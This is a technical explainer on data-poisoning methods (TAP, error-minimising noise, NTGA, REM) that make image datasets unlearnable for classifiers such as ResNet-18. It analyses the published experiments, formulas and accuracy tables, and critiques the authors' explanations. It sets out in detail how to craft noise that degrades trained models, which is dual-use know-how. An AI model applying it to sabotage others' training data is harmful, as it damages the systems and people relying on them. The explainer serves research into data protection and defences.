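The EM figure matches the one Huang and colleagues published, so it may come from their paper rather than from a new run under the same conditions. Even so, the gap is wide, and 6.25 per cent is below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The noise also works on other networks. GoogLeNet, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 all had accuracies between 6 and 7.2 per cent, and the older VGG-19 had 11 per cent. The owner didn't need to know the victim's architecture, starting weights or training settings.

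A smaller budget weakens the noise, as Fowl and colleagues note.

TAP's best-known figure, 6.25 per cent, comes from the untargeted form of the attack, despite the method's name. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute it to the targeted form, but the workshop version of the TAP paper already reports it and gives only the untargeted objective. When they made targeted noise with the released code, they got 8.15 per cent, so the choice of form seems to matter little on CIFAR-10.

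On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Fowl and colleagues found that the targeted form lowered clean accuracy from 66.56 to 1.45 per cent, while the untargeted form lowered it only to 36.63 per cent.

This is probably because ImageNet has many closely related classes, including over a hundred breeds of dog. The easiest way to raise the loss on a picture of one breed of terrier is to make it look slightly more like another. A victim trained on such images may confuse the two breeds but still learn what terriers look like. Different pictures of the same breed may also be pushed towards different neighbouring classes, so their noise has less in common. A permutation avoids both problems because it gives every picture in a class the same target, which can be an unrelated class such as teapots. CIFAR-10 has only ten fairly distinct classes, so even the nearest wrong class is usually quite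 different.

Fowl and colleagues released an altered copy of ImageNet, called ImageNet-P, so that others could test how well the protection holds up.

### Does the noise really contain features of the wrong class?

Fowl and colleagues explain these results with an idea from Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 work on adversarial examples. Images contain faint patterns that help a network classify them, although people don't notice these patterns and small changes can disrupt them. An attack that makes the surrogate classify a dog as a cat adds faint patterns typical of cats. The victim trains on images labelled "dog" that contain these patterns, and learns to associate them with dogs. A clean picture of a cat contains the same patterns, so the victim classifies it as a dog.

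Random noise of the same size as the adversarial noise also makes images look unnatural to a network, but it lowers accuracy by only four points. This counts against the rival explanation that adversarial noise works simply by making images so unnatural that training on them doesn't help a network classify clean photographs. Fowl and colleagues ran three further checks.

A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images classified 99.99 per cent of them correctly, but only 6.16 per cent of their clean originals. Four other architectures gave similar results, all above 99.9 per cent on the altered images and between 6 and 11 per cent on the originals. Removing the noise is therefore enough to change the victim's answers. This failure is different from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on the pictures it has memorised and badly on new ones. It also does not fit the idea behind EM that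 there is nothing to learn, because the victim learns the altered images almost perfectly.

If the wrong-class argument is right, pushing dogs towards cats should make the victim classify clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues pushed every class towards one chosen wrong class and found that the surrogate's predictions on the altered images showed the same pattern of confusions as the victim's predictions on clean test images. This is hard to explain if the noise is an arbitrary mark that identifies each class, because a victim that relied on such marks would have no reason to confuse cats with dogs when the marks were missing. The wrong-class argument also explains how accuracy can fall below chance, which requires systematic rather than random mistakes.

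In the most direct check, Fowl and colleagues kept the altered images but gave each one the label that the surrogate assigned to it, so a dog altered to look like a cat was now labelled "cat". A person would consider nearly all of these labels wrong. The table shows the clean CIFAR-10 accuracy of victims trained with different labels. A "single" label names only the surrogate's top class, while "full probabilities" gives the victim the surrogate's probability for every class.

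| Training images and labels | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CIFAR-10, true labels | 6.25% | 10.98% | 7.16% |
| Altered CIFAR-10, surrogate's full probabilities | 75.69% | 75.88% | 70.26% |
| Altered CIFAR-10, surrogate's single label | 78.98% | 74.95% | 78.55% |
| House numbers (SVHN), surrogate's single label | 30.19% | 31.13% | 40.31% |

Relabelling raises a ResNet-18's accuracy from 6.25 to 75.69 per cent, or to 78.98 with single labels. The victim learned to recognise real cats from pictures of other things labelled "cat". Their visible content could only mislead it, so the useful information must have come from the noise.

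Some of the improvement might come from the surrogate's labels, because a network's labels carry information about how it separates the classes even when the images are unrelated to the task. To test this, Fowl and colleagues had the CIFAR-10 surrogate label photographs of house numbers, then trained new networks on them (last row of the table). These networks scored 30 to 40 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 images, well above chance, so the labels do carry some of this information. But networks trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images score much higher, so most of the recovery must depend on the images.

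This is strong evidence that adversarial noise contains features of other classes that carry over to clean photographs. The evidence is slightly weaker for targeted noise, because these figures also appear in the workshop version and so probably come from untargeted noise. The noise may also work partly for a simpler reason. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* argues that noise succeeds when a linear model can easily separate it by class, whatever it resembles. A later section compares the two explanations.

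Relabelling is a weak defence for a victim who lacks the surrogate. In the targeted form, however, the surrogate's label is nearly always $g(y)$, so anyone who knew the permutation could relabel the whole dataset without the surrogate. A victim with a few clean, labelled images might work out the permutation from which classes the trained model confuses. The owner should therefore keep $g$ secret. The permutation's regularity, which helps greatly on ImageNet, is also a possible weakness.

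### The dispute over error-maximising noise

Earlier in 2021, Huang and colleagues had tried noise that raises the loss and concluded that it doesn't stop a network from learning when applied to each image separately. They used a ResNet-18 surrogate trained in advance, CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-18 victim, which is close to the set-up that later gave 6.25 per cent. They argued that this sample-wise noise has no explicit connection with the label, so a model can ignore only images whose loss is already low, and images with a high loss would have more influence on training.

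The relabelling experiment shows that this argument is incomplete. Each image has its own noise, but the patterns can still have something in common because they all use features the surrogate associates with particular classes. A high loss may well give an image more influence on training, but that influence can be harmful.

Some of Huang and colleagues' own results already pointed this way. Class-wise error-maximising noise did hurt their victim models, whose clean accuracy never exceeded 50 per cent. Huang and colleagues also tested class-wise noise as a backdoor trigger, adding one class's noise to test images from other classes and counting how often the victim predicted that class. With error-maximising noise on 20 per cent of the training images, the victim did so more than 75 per cent of the time. EM and random noise had to be on at least 80 per cent of the images to work as well.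 Victims evidently learn error-maximising noise very readily, at least when all the images in a class share it.

The obvious difference between the two studies is that Huang and colleagues used 20 PGD steps and Fowl and colleagues used 250. To test the effect of this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues varied the number of steps used to make targeted noise, with both plain PGD and MI-FGSM, a variant that carries momentum from one step to the next. The table gives the final clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on each version of the poisoned data.

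| Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 61.84% | 11.59% | 8.15% |
| MI-FGSM | 25.27% | 14.58% | 12.36% |

Going from 10 to 100 steps of PGD makes a huge difference. The change from 100 to 250 steps is harder to interpret because the 10- and 100-step runs used a ResNet-50 surrogate, while the 250-step run used a ResNet-18. Twenty steps may well be too few for plain PGD to find noise with strong features of another class, and this is probably the main explanation.

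The number of steps can't fully explain why Huang and colleagues' attack did so little damage, however. They used twenty steps, but ten steps of MI-FGSM are enough to bring accuracy down to 25 per cent. Fowl and colleagues also count FGSM, which takes a single step, among the attacks that produce effective noise, though PGD did best.

Two other differences may have contributed. The first is that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues aimed their PGD and MI-FGSM noise at a fixed wrong class, whereas Huang and colleagues only raised the loss on the true one. A short untargeted run might push images of the same class in many directions, leaving the victim with few consistent features to learn. Fowl and colleagues also report that untargeted noise can be unstable, so one failed attempt is weak evidence against it. The second difference is that Fowl and colleagues build augmentation into the attack. Huang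 and colleagues don't mention doing this, although their victims trained with random shifts and crops. But Fowl and colleagues found that the attack worked across a wide range of attack types, step counts, augmentations and surrogates, so it is unlikely that any one of these settings is essential.

Stronger adversarial attacks do not always make better training noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the altered images fooled four other networks trained on clean data. Ten-step PGD noise fooled them only 17 per cent of the time on average and 250-step noise 92 per cent, which is consistent with stronger attacks making better training noise. But another attack, which recolours and slightly warps the image as well as adding noise, fooled them 91 per cent of the time, and a victim trained on its images still reached 80 per cent clean accuracy. MI-FGSM with 250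 steps fooled them 38 per cent of the time, yet a victim trained on its images reached only 12 per cent clean accuracy.

These results are a problem for the simplest version of the wrong-class argument. With the recolouring attack, victims mostly don't learn to associate features of the wrong class with the true label, even though the images look like the wrong class to several independent networks and so presumably contain those features. A new network may find the features harder to learn than the picture itself, or they may vary too much from image to image. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right, and nobody has yet shown exactly why Huang and colleagues' noise failed.

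TAP can also be weak early in training, even when its final results are strong. A model trained on data with 250-step noise reached 57 per cent clean accuracy at epoch 8 before falling to 8 per cent, so it evidently learned a good deal from the images first. With sample-wise EM, clean accuracy in the same experiments peaked at 34 per cent. A data owner who expects the victim to stop training when clean accuracy peaks might therefore prefer EM, even though final accuracy is lower with TAP.

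### The need for a surrogate trained on clean data

EM and TAP both need a surrogate network. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) describes this as a drawback compared with noise that the owner can generate without one. An EM surrogate starts untrained and learns alongside the noise, but a TAP surrogate must already be able to tell the classes apart, because the attack can only add features that the surrogate has learned. An untrained network's gradients would change an image of a dog without adding anything characteristic of cats.

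Fowl and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. A company that wants to protect a large labelled collection can train the surrogate on it before releasing it. The surrogate doesn't have to match the victim's architecture or be especially refined. Most of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' surrogates were ResNet-18s trained for 40 epochs. Someone with a few dozen photographs usually can't train a good classifier on them, and would have to use a network already trained on similar pictures with suitable classes.

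## Neural tangent generalisation attacks (NTGA): predicting the result of training with a kernel

Unlike EM and TAP, NTGA directly raises the trained network's loss on clean images. To do this, the data owner needs to know what a network trained on the altered images would predict for clean ones, without training a new network after every change to the noise. Yuan and Wu use a formula for the average prediction of infinitely wide networks after any number of training steps.

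### A similarity score based on gradients

Training a network on one image also changes its output for others. A step that raises the "dog" output for a poodle will probably raise it for a spaniel too, because many of the same weights affect both outputs in the same way. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect. For a network with a single output $f(x;\theta)$, it is the dot product of two gradients:

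$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

Each gradient lists how much the output would change if each weight increased slightly. When the two gradients point in similar directions, $k$ is large, and training on $x$ also changes the output for $x'$. If they are nearly orthogonal, $k$ is close to zero and training on $x$ has little effect on that output. The kernel therefore scores the similarity of two images by how the network's outputs for them depend on its weights, rather than by how alike they look to a person.

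For the linear classifier in the section on EM, the gradient of $w\cdot x+b$ with respect to the weights and bias is the image $x$ with a 1 appended for the bias, so the kernel is $x\cdot x'+1$. This kernel doesn't depend on the weights, so it stays the same throughout training. In a deep network the gradients depend on the weights, so the kernel is random at the start and changes as the network learns.

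Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that both complications disappear in the limit of infinite width, where width is the number of units in a fully connected layer or channels in a convolutional one. In that limit, the kernel's value for each pair of images doesn't depend on the particular random starting weights and doesn't change during training. The kernel depends only on the network's design and on how widely the starting weights vary.

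This happens because a very wide network has so many weights that tiny changes to each add up to a large change in the output, which leaves the gradients almost unchanged. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found that the relative change in the kernel over training was roughly inversely proportional to the width, in networks trained on 128 images of handwritten digits.

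### The prediction formula

Once the kernel is fixed, training has an exact solution. Let $X$ be the $n$ training images, $Y$ their labels, and $K_{nn}$ the $n\times n$ matrix of their similarities to one another. If the victim minimises squared error by gradient descent in very small steps, the outputs on the training images follow

$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(X)=-\eta K_{nn}\big(f_t(X)-Y\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each output moves in response to its own error and to the errors on similar images. Solving this equation and applying the same kernel to a set of validation images gives the formula that Yuan and Wu use:

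$$\bar f_t(X_v)=K_{vn}\,K_{nn}^{-1}\,\big(I-e^{-\eta K_{nn}t}\big)\,Y.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $Y$ holds the training labels, with one column per class if there are more than two. The factor in brackets grows from zero at the start of training to the identity matrix $I$ at the end, so $(I-e^{-\eta K_{nn}t})Y$ is the network's average output on the training images after $t$ steps. The inverse $K_{nn}^{-1}$ corrects for overlap, so that ten near-copies of one picture don't count ten times. $K_{vn}$ contains the similarity of every validation image to every training image, and multiplying by it applies what the network has learned to the validation images.

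The bar over $f$ marks an average over random starting weights. A single network's predictions also include a term from its random outputs before training, but that term averages to zero.

### A worked example with two training images

Take one training image labelled $+1$ and another labelled $-1$. Each has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.2 with the other. A clean test image, whose true label is $+1$, has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second:

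$$K_{nn}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_{vn}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $K_{nn}$ by $Y$ gives $0.8\,Y$. For these labels, then, the inverse amounts to dividing by 0.8, and the matrix exponential to multiplying by $e^{-0.8\eta t}$. The prediction is

$$\bar f_t=\frac{0.6-0.4}{0.8}\big(1-e^{-0.8\eta t}\big)=0.25\,\big(1-e^{-0.8\eta t}\big).$$

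After full training, the prediction reaches 0.25, which is correct because it is positive. If the owner adds noise to the two training images that changes their similarities to the test image to 0.45 and 0.55, the fully trained prediction becomes $(0.45-0.55)/0.8=-0.125$. The network now misclassifies the test image, although neither that image nor the labels have changed.

The factor $1-e^{-0.8\eta t}$ measures how far training has progressed. At $\eta t=1$ it is 0.55, so the clean prediction is 0.14 and the poisoned one is −0.07. At $\eta t=5$ it is 0.98, and training is nearly complete.

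Real noise would also change how similar the training images are to each other. If their similarity rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the 0.8 in the formula would become 0.5. The poisoned prediction would end up lower, at −0.2, but would take longer to reach that value. The owner's calculation has to allow for both effects.

### The objective and the algorithm

Yuan and Wu put the formula into the bilevel problem in place of the trained network. The owner then solves

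$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\hat K_{vn}\,\hat K_{nn}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\hat K_{nn}t}\big)Y,\ Y_v\Big),$$

where the hats mean that the similarities come from the altered training images $x_i+\delta_i$. The validation images stay clean, and $Y_v$ holds their labels. The victim's weights no longer appear, so there is no inner training problem to solve. To find the gradient, the owner works back through the kernel, one matrix inverse and one matrix exponential, instead of through tens of thousands of training steps.

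The rest is PGD in the direction that raises the loss:

1. Compute the similarities from the current altered images.
2. Use the formula to predict the validation labels after $t$ steps, and compute the loss.
3. Move every pixel value of every training image one step in the direction that raises this loss, and clip the noise to the budget.

Yuan and Wu repeat this only ten times. On CIFAR-10 their step size is 0.003, so ten steps in one direction add up to 0.03, just under the budget of 8/255.

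NTGA uses two kernels as surrogates. One describes fully connected networks with five layers, and the other describes networks with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The convolutional kernel leaves out pooling, the step that averages features across the picture, because including it would require too much computation. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) needed around 1,200 hours of GPU time to compute a kernel with pooling for all of CIFAR-10.

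### Joint noise and the use of blocks

With TAP, the noise for one image doesn't depend on the noise for any other, because the surrogate's weights are fixed. In NTGA, the matrix $\hat K_{nn}$ links all the training images, so the best change to one depends on the changes to the others. Yuan and Wu call the result collaborative perturbations. In the two-image example, the noise had to shift each similarity by a large amount, 0.15. A prediction based on thousands of training images adds up thousands of weighted similarities, so its sign can change even if each similarity shifts much less.

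The drawback of NTGA is that it needs a lot of memory and computation. According to their supplement, Yuan and Wu set aside 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation, which leaves 40,000 and a matrix with 1.6 billion entries. The time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of images, so they split the training set into blocks and solve the problem separately for each. With ten blocks of 4,000 images, the matrices have a tenth as many entries in total, and inverting them takes about a hundredth of the computation.

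Larger blocks give much stronger noise. The table shows clean accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with noise from the fully connected kernel. FNN and CNN are ordinary, finite versions of the two surrogate networks.

| Images per block | FNN | CNN | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 49.6 | 78.1 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| 1 | 49.2 | 77.8 | 89.8 | 91.1 |
| 100 | 37.0 | 69.0 | 80.3 | 83.8 |
| 1,000 | 22.8 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 58.4 |
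| 4,000 | 20.6 | 36.1 | 39.7 | 47.4 |

Yuan and Wu conclude that collaboration is a key to NTGA's success. That may well be right, but the block size also sets how many images the simulated network learns from. With a block of one instead of 4,000, the formula predicts what a network would learn from a single image. Such a network would give nearly everything the same label, with or without noise, so the surrogate is a poor guide to a victim that trains on the whole set. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of computing the noise jointly.

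The figures for 4,000 images match Yuan and Wu's main results for $t=4096$, which is fairly late in training. The benefit of large blocks may be smaller early in training. When $\eta t$ is very small, the formula reduces to $\eta t\,K_{vn}Y$, which doesn't depend on the similarities between training images. The owner can then do nearly as well by treating each image separately, making it less similar to validation images of its own class and more similar to those of other classes.

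### When the noise takes effect, and how it looks

The owner has to choose $t$, the point in training at which the predicted loss should be high. Infinity is a bad choice because it maximises the damage to a fully trained network, and victims usually stop training earlier.

A network learns some patterns of labels across the training set faster than others. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. After training for time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$, the network has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Jacot and colleagues pointed out that this gives a theoretical reason for early stopping, since the network learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first.

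Suppose a test image's prediction is the sum of a helpful part that the network learns quickly and a harmful part that it learns slowly:

$$0.2\,\big(1-e^{-\eta t}\big)-0.3\,\big(1-e^{-0.01\,\eta t}\big).$$

The fully trained network predicts −0.1, which is wrong. But at $\eta t=10$ the prediction is still about $+0.17$, and it doesn't turn negative until $\eta t$ is about 110. A victim who stops training before then gets a working model. Noise optimised for a small $t$ therefore has to exploit patterns that the network learns early.

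In Yuan and Wu's predictions for CIFAR-10, noise made for $t=\infty$ was the most harmful after a million steps, but a victim using early stopping would have finished long before then. The formula also predicts when clean accuracy peaks, and these predictions agreed well with real fully connected networks. The data owner can therefore use it to choose $t$ before releasing anything, provided they can roughly guess the victim's type of network.

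Small values of $t$ produce noise in broad, smooth patches, and large values produce fine-grained noise. This fits earlier findings that networks learn smooth patterns first. The smooth noise is hard to notice on high-resolution photographs, and Yuan and Wu say their released ImageNet examples differ from the originals only in hue. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that converting the images to greyscale weakens NTGA considerably, although Yuan and Wu had suggested in their conference talk that such noise may be hard to remove by image processing.

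### Results on known and unknown architectures

Yuan and Wu tested the noise on victims with the same architecture as the surrogate and on victims with quite different ones. Unlike the surrogate, the matching victims have finite width, with 512 units per layer in the FNN and 64 channels per convolutional layer in the CNN. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 also differ from the surrogate in nearly everything else, including having many more layers, using a different loss function, and training with random flips and crops. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for each value of $t$.

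| Kernel | Victim | No noise | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 4096 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | FNN (same design) | 50 | 36 | 35 | 33 | 26 | 21 | 44 |
| Fully connected | CNN | 78 | 48 | 47 | 45 | 43 | 36 | 77 |
| Fully connected | ResNet-18 | 92 | 40 | 38 | 37 | 39 | 40 | 90 |
| Fully connected | DenseNet-121 | 93 | 47 | 45 | 43 | 48 | 47 | 91 |
| Convolutional | CNN (same design) | 78 | 41 | 41 | 42 | 48 | 48 | 66 |
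| Convolutional | FNN | 50 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 27 | 25 | 34 |
| Convolutional | ResNet-18 | 92 | 35 | 33 | 35 | 45 | 53 | 81 |
| Convolutional | DenseNet-121 | 93 | 44 | 38 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 83 |

The most important result is for ResNet-18, because it shows that the noise works on networks very unlike the surrogate. With the convolutional kernel, the victim's accuracy falls from 91.92 to 33.29 per cent at $t=8$, but only to 81 per cent at $t=\infty$. With the fully connected kernel at $t=\infty$, it falls only to 90 per cent, so a poor choice of $t$ can remove nearly all the protection.

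DeepConfuse, the noise generator described earlier, reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 41 per cent and DenseNet-121's to 55 per cent, so NTGA does better with a suitable $t$. Hapuarachchi and Xiong write that NTGA doesn't outperform DeepConfuse when the owner knows the architecture. The original figures contradict this, since DeepConfuse leaves the matching CNN with 45 per cent accuracy and NTGA leaves it with 41 per cent. NTGA does worse only when $t$ is 512 or higher.

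Convolutional victims mostly do worst with a small $t$, and fully connected ones with a large $t$. Yuan and Wu think this is because convolutional networks learn from images more efficiently, so the noise has to act sooner.

The effect is even greater on MNIST, where the attack with the convolutional kernel cuts a fully connected network's accuracy from 96 to under 5 per cent. But the budget there was 0.3, nearly ten times as large as on CIFAR-10.

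NTGA was much less effective on ImageNet photographs. Yuan and Wu used only two of the thousand classes, bulbuls (a kind of songbird) and jellyfish, with 2,600 training images and a budget of 0.1. In the attack's best results, accuracy fell from 99.8 to 76.4 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 98.4 to 72.8 per cent for DenseNet-121. The lowest accuracy for any victim was 62 per cent, for the small CNN, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 still classified about three-quarters of the images correctly, so they evidently learned something about the pictures, although Yuan and Wu say that NTGA makes both models useless in most practical situations.

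The paper doesn't explain why the results are so much weaker here. The two classes may be too easy to tell apart. Networks trained on clean data classify them almost perfectly, so a victim may learn the real difference before the noise can interfere. This fits with the noise working best on both large networks at $t=1$, except that the convolutional kernel's noise worked slightly better on DenseNet-121 at $t=64$.

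### Can infinitely wide networks stand in for real ones?

Yuan and Wu give three reasons why noise from their kernels should work on other networks. One is that the formula averages over infinitely many random starting points, so the noise can't depend on one particular set of weights. This is a good argument, but all those networks share one architecture. Another is a theorem that wide enough networks can approximate any function, from which they infer that the surrogate covers victims of any architecture. This doesn't follow, because the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. The formula gives the one function that training reaches on average, and another architecture may reach a very different function from the same images.

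Yuan and Wu's remaining argument is that noise should transfer better if the validation loss changes gradually as the noise changes. PGD is then more likely to find noise that does harm over a wide region, and such noise should still work if the victim's loss surface is slightly different. To test this, they measured how sharply the loss curves in different directions as the training images change. The curvature became more even as networks got wider, up to 1,024 units or 512 channels. This evidence is indirect, since curvature can be even without being small, and they had to extrapolate from these widths to infinity.

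A more direct test replaced the ten PGD steps with a single large one. If the surface is smooth, the gradient at the start should remain a good direction all the way to the edge of the budget. The results on CIFAR-10 fit this well for small $t$. With the convolutional kernel and $t=8$, ResNet-18 reached 32.5 per cent accuracy after the one-step attack and 33.3 per cent after the ten-step one.

Yuan and Wu conclude that the number of steps makes no significant difference, but their MNIST results don't support this for large $t$. With the fully connected kernel at $t=512$, a matching victim had 1.2 per cent accuracy after the ten-step attack and 44 per cent after the one-step attack. At $t=4096$ the figures were 6 and 75 per cent. The larger budget on MNIST makes this a harder test, because a single step has to cover more distance, but the surface is evidently not smooth enough for one step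 when the owner aims at a late point in training.

The supplement also has a test in which the noise worked across 1,200 combinations of depth and starting-weight variance. But the victims were infinitely wide networks simulated with the formula, so the test can't show whether the formula describes real networks. A comparison with a real fully connected network is more useful for that, and the predicted accuracy closely followed the measured accuracy on both clean and altered images.

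The kernel is a worse match for the convolutional networks normally used on photographs. In their 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that infinitely wide networks were more accurate than finite ones if they were fully connected or convolutional without pooling, but less accurate if they were convolutional with pooling. Large learning rates and weight decay, both common in practice, also made finite networks behave differently from infinite ones. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) describes earlier tests in which a wide ResNet agreed with its kernel until late in training, but widened versions of VGG-11 and ResNet-18 agreed poorly with theirs.

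In the table, the CNN victim unexpectedly does worse with noise from the fully connected kernel (36 per cent) than with noise from the convolutional kernel (41 per cent), probably because the convolutional kernel lacks pooling. Yuan and Wu note that, at infinite width, convolutional networks without pooling behave much like fully connected ones, so their convolutional surrogate may capture little of what distinguishes a convolutional network.

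Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a convolutional network's test error fell faster with more training data than its kernel's did. They trained both to tell dogs from horses, using increasing numbers of images, and fitted the test error to a power of the training-set size. The exponent was 0.307 for the network and 0.213 for the kernel, which represents an infinitely wide version of the network. With ten times as many images, the network's error falls by about half, but the kernel's by only about 39 per cent. Networks from a quarter to sixteen times the usual width also did better than the kernel, so real networks are far from the infinite-width limit.

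The usual explanation is that a real network's kernel changes as the network learns features, while the infinite kernel stays fixed. Vyas and colleagues found that the kernel kept improving through most of training. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that this is not the whole reason. Kernels did worse than finite networks even when Sernau stopped the networks from learning features. The gap disappeared with a new kernel based on Adam, a more elaborate form of gradient descent. If Sernau is right, NTGA might also benefit from such a kernel, because its formula assumes plain gradient descent.

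Even so, NTGA can work on real networks. Its surrogate doesn't need to predict the victim's accuracy correctly as long as it finds noise that lowers that accuracy, and the fall to 33 per cent on ResNet-18 is strong evidence that it does. But success on a kernel doesn't guarantee success on a network, as *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) found with a different kind of poisoning. The theory also explains less of NTGA's success than Yuan and Wu suggest. The noise may simply be easy for any network to learn, which a later section examines.

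Transfer to ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 is worst for $t=\infty$. We would expect this if the fixed kernel becomes a poorer approximation as training goes on, although early stopping could produce the same pattern.

The formula also assumes that the victim starts from random weights. Hapuarachchi and Xiong instead took a ResNet-50 already trained on other images and trained it further on altered CIFAR-10 images. It reached 55 per cent clean accuracy with NTGA noise and 31 per cent with EM noise. They also cite experiments in which NTGA failed against SimCLR, a method that learns features without labels by comparing different versions of the same picture. NTGA's formula uses the labels $Y$, so it doesn't describe training without labels.

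## Robust error-minimising noise (REM): allowing for adversarial training

EM, TAP and NTGA all compute their noise for a victim who uses standard training. A victim who switches to adversarial training can recover nearly all the lost accuracy. Huang and colleagues acknowledged in an appendix that EM was less resistant to adversarial training. EM noise still harmed adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 when they raised the noise budget to 24/255, but this is three times the usual budget and makes the noise much easier to see. They also suggested building the noise only from robust features, which survive small perturbations, because adversarial training forces a network to rely on them.

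In REM, Fu and colleagues kept EM's idea of lowering the loss in advance but changed which loss the owner lowers.

### Why EM noise stops working

EM lowers the loss on the altered image, but a victim using adversarial training fits a copy perturbed by PGD, which has a higher loss. If a high loss means there is more to learn, which is the premise behind EM, then PGD restores the training signal that the noise removed.

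The linear example from the section on EM shows the size of the effect. There, the noise raised an image's margin from 1 to 5.8 and cut the loss from 0.31 to 0.003. With a training radius of 4/255, the victim's perturbation can lower any margin by

$$\frac{4}{255}\times3072\times0.05\approx2.4,$$

which brings the altered image down to 3.4 and raises its loss about tenfold, to 0.03.

Fu and colleagues checked their diagnosis by plotting the training loss on clean and altered CIFAR-10 images at several training radii. EM noise lowers the loss much less in adversarial training than in standard training. As the radius grows, the EM curve approaches the clean curve until the two coincide. With REM noise, the loss stays low throughout.

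These curves show that EM noise no longer helps the victim fit its training images, but they don't really explain why. The training loss will be low whenever the victim can read the labels off the noise, so a high loss may just be another sign that the noise has failed. The linear example also predicts a much milder failure. Even after the worst perturbation, the altered image has a loss of 0.03, compared with 1.6 for a clean image under the same attack, so a linear victim would still gain a lot by using the noise. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on EM data with a radius of 4/255 reaches 88.6 per cent clean accuracy, almost the same as the 89.5 per cent it reaches on unaltered data.

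The likely reason is that the noise was computed on a surrogate in standard training, whereas adversarial training produces quite different weights. The noise raises the margin by 4.8 only for the surrogate's own weights, and may do little for adversarially trained ones. This explanation is close to Huang and colleagues' point about robust features, and later experiments with REM support it.

### The objective

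REM adds an imaginary adversary to EM's objective. Let $R_\theta(x,y)$ be the loss on an image after the worst perturbation $a$ within a given radius:

$$R_\theta(x,y)=\max_{\|a\|\le\rho_d}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+a),y\big).$$

The owner then solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho_u}\ R_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

Here $\rho_u$ is the noise budget and $\rho_d$ is the design radius. (Fu and colleagues write the design radius as $\rho_a$, the same symbol they use for the victim's training radius. The two can differ, because the owner has to guess what the victim will do.)

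The owner computes all three variables before releasing any images. The noise $\delta_i$ is the owner's choice and the only one of the three that ends up in the released images. The perturbation $a$ simulates what PGD would do to the image during the victim's adversarial training, and the owner discards it afterwards. The weights $\theta$ belong to the surrogate, which stands in for the victim's model.

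For any given noise, the maximisation finds the perturbation that raises the loss most. The inner minimisation chooses the noise that keeps this maximum loss as low as possible. The outer minimisation trains the surrogate on images containing both the noise and the perturbation, so the surrogate is adversarially trained on the noised data.

For a linear surrogate with fixed weights, we can solve the inner problem by hand. The adversary lowers the margin by $\rho_d\sum_j|w_j|$ whatever the noise is, so the owner's best noise is still $\rho_u\,y\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$, the same as EM's. The adversary can therefore affect the noise only by changing the weights that the surrogate learns. In a deep network the worst perturbation does depend on the noise, but the linear case gives some reason to doubt that the owner needs an adversary while computing the noise.

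### The limit on the radius

The owner can't choose the design radius freely. Suppose that it is at least as large as the noise budget, so $\rho_u\le\rho_d$, and take any noise $\delta$ within the budget. The adversary can then choose $a=-\delta$, because this perturbation is no larger than $\rho_d$. It cancels the noise and gives back the clean image. The adversary's best choice must raise the loss at least this much, so

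$$R_\theta(x+\delta,y)\ \ge\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta-\delta),y\big)=\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big).$$

This is true for every permitted $\delta$, including the best one. Whatever noise the owner picks, the loss can't fall below its clean value.

In the linear example, the margin after both changes is $1+(\rho_u-\rho_d)\times153.6$, where 153.6 is the sum of the absolute weights. With a budget $\rho_u$ of 8/255 and a design radius $\rho_d$ of 4/255, the margin is 3.4. If the budget and design radius are equal, the margin returns to 1 and the loss returns to its clean value of 0.31.

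The real victim can perform the same cancellation, with its training radius in place of $\rho_d$. To resist that radius by lowering the loss, the owner therefore needs a noise budget larger than the radius. For example, resisting a radius of 8/255 requires noise above 8/255, which is harder to hide.

Fu and colleagues conclude that noise within the design radius can't suppress any learnable knowledge, even in standard training. The inequality doesn't prove this, because it compares losses for one set of weights, and TAP noise can ruin a victim's accuracy while raising the surrogate's loss. The inequality rules out only the harm that REM does by lowering the training loss. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) challenge the wider consensus that noise hardly harms adversarial training once the training radius reaches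 the noise budget.

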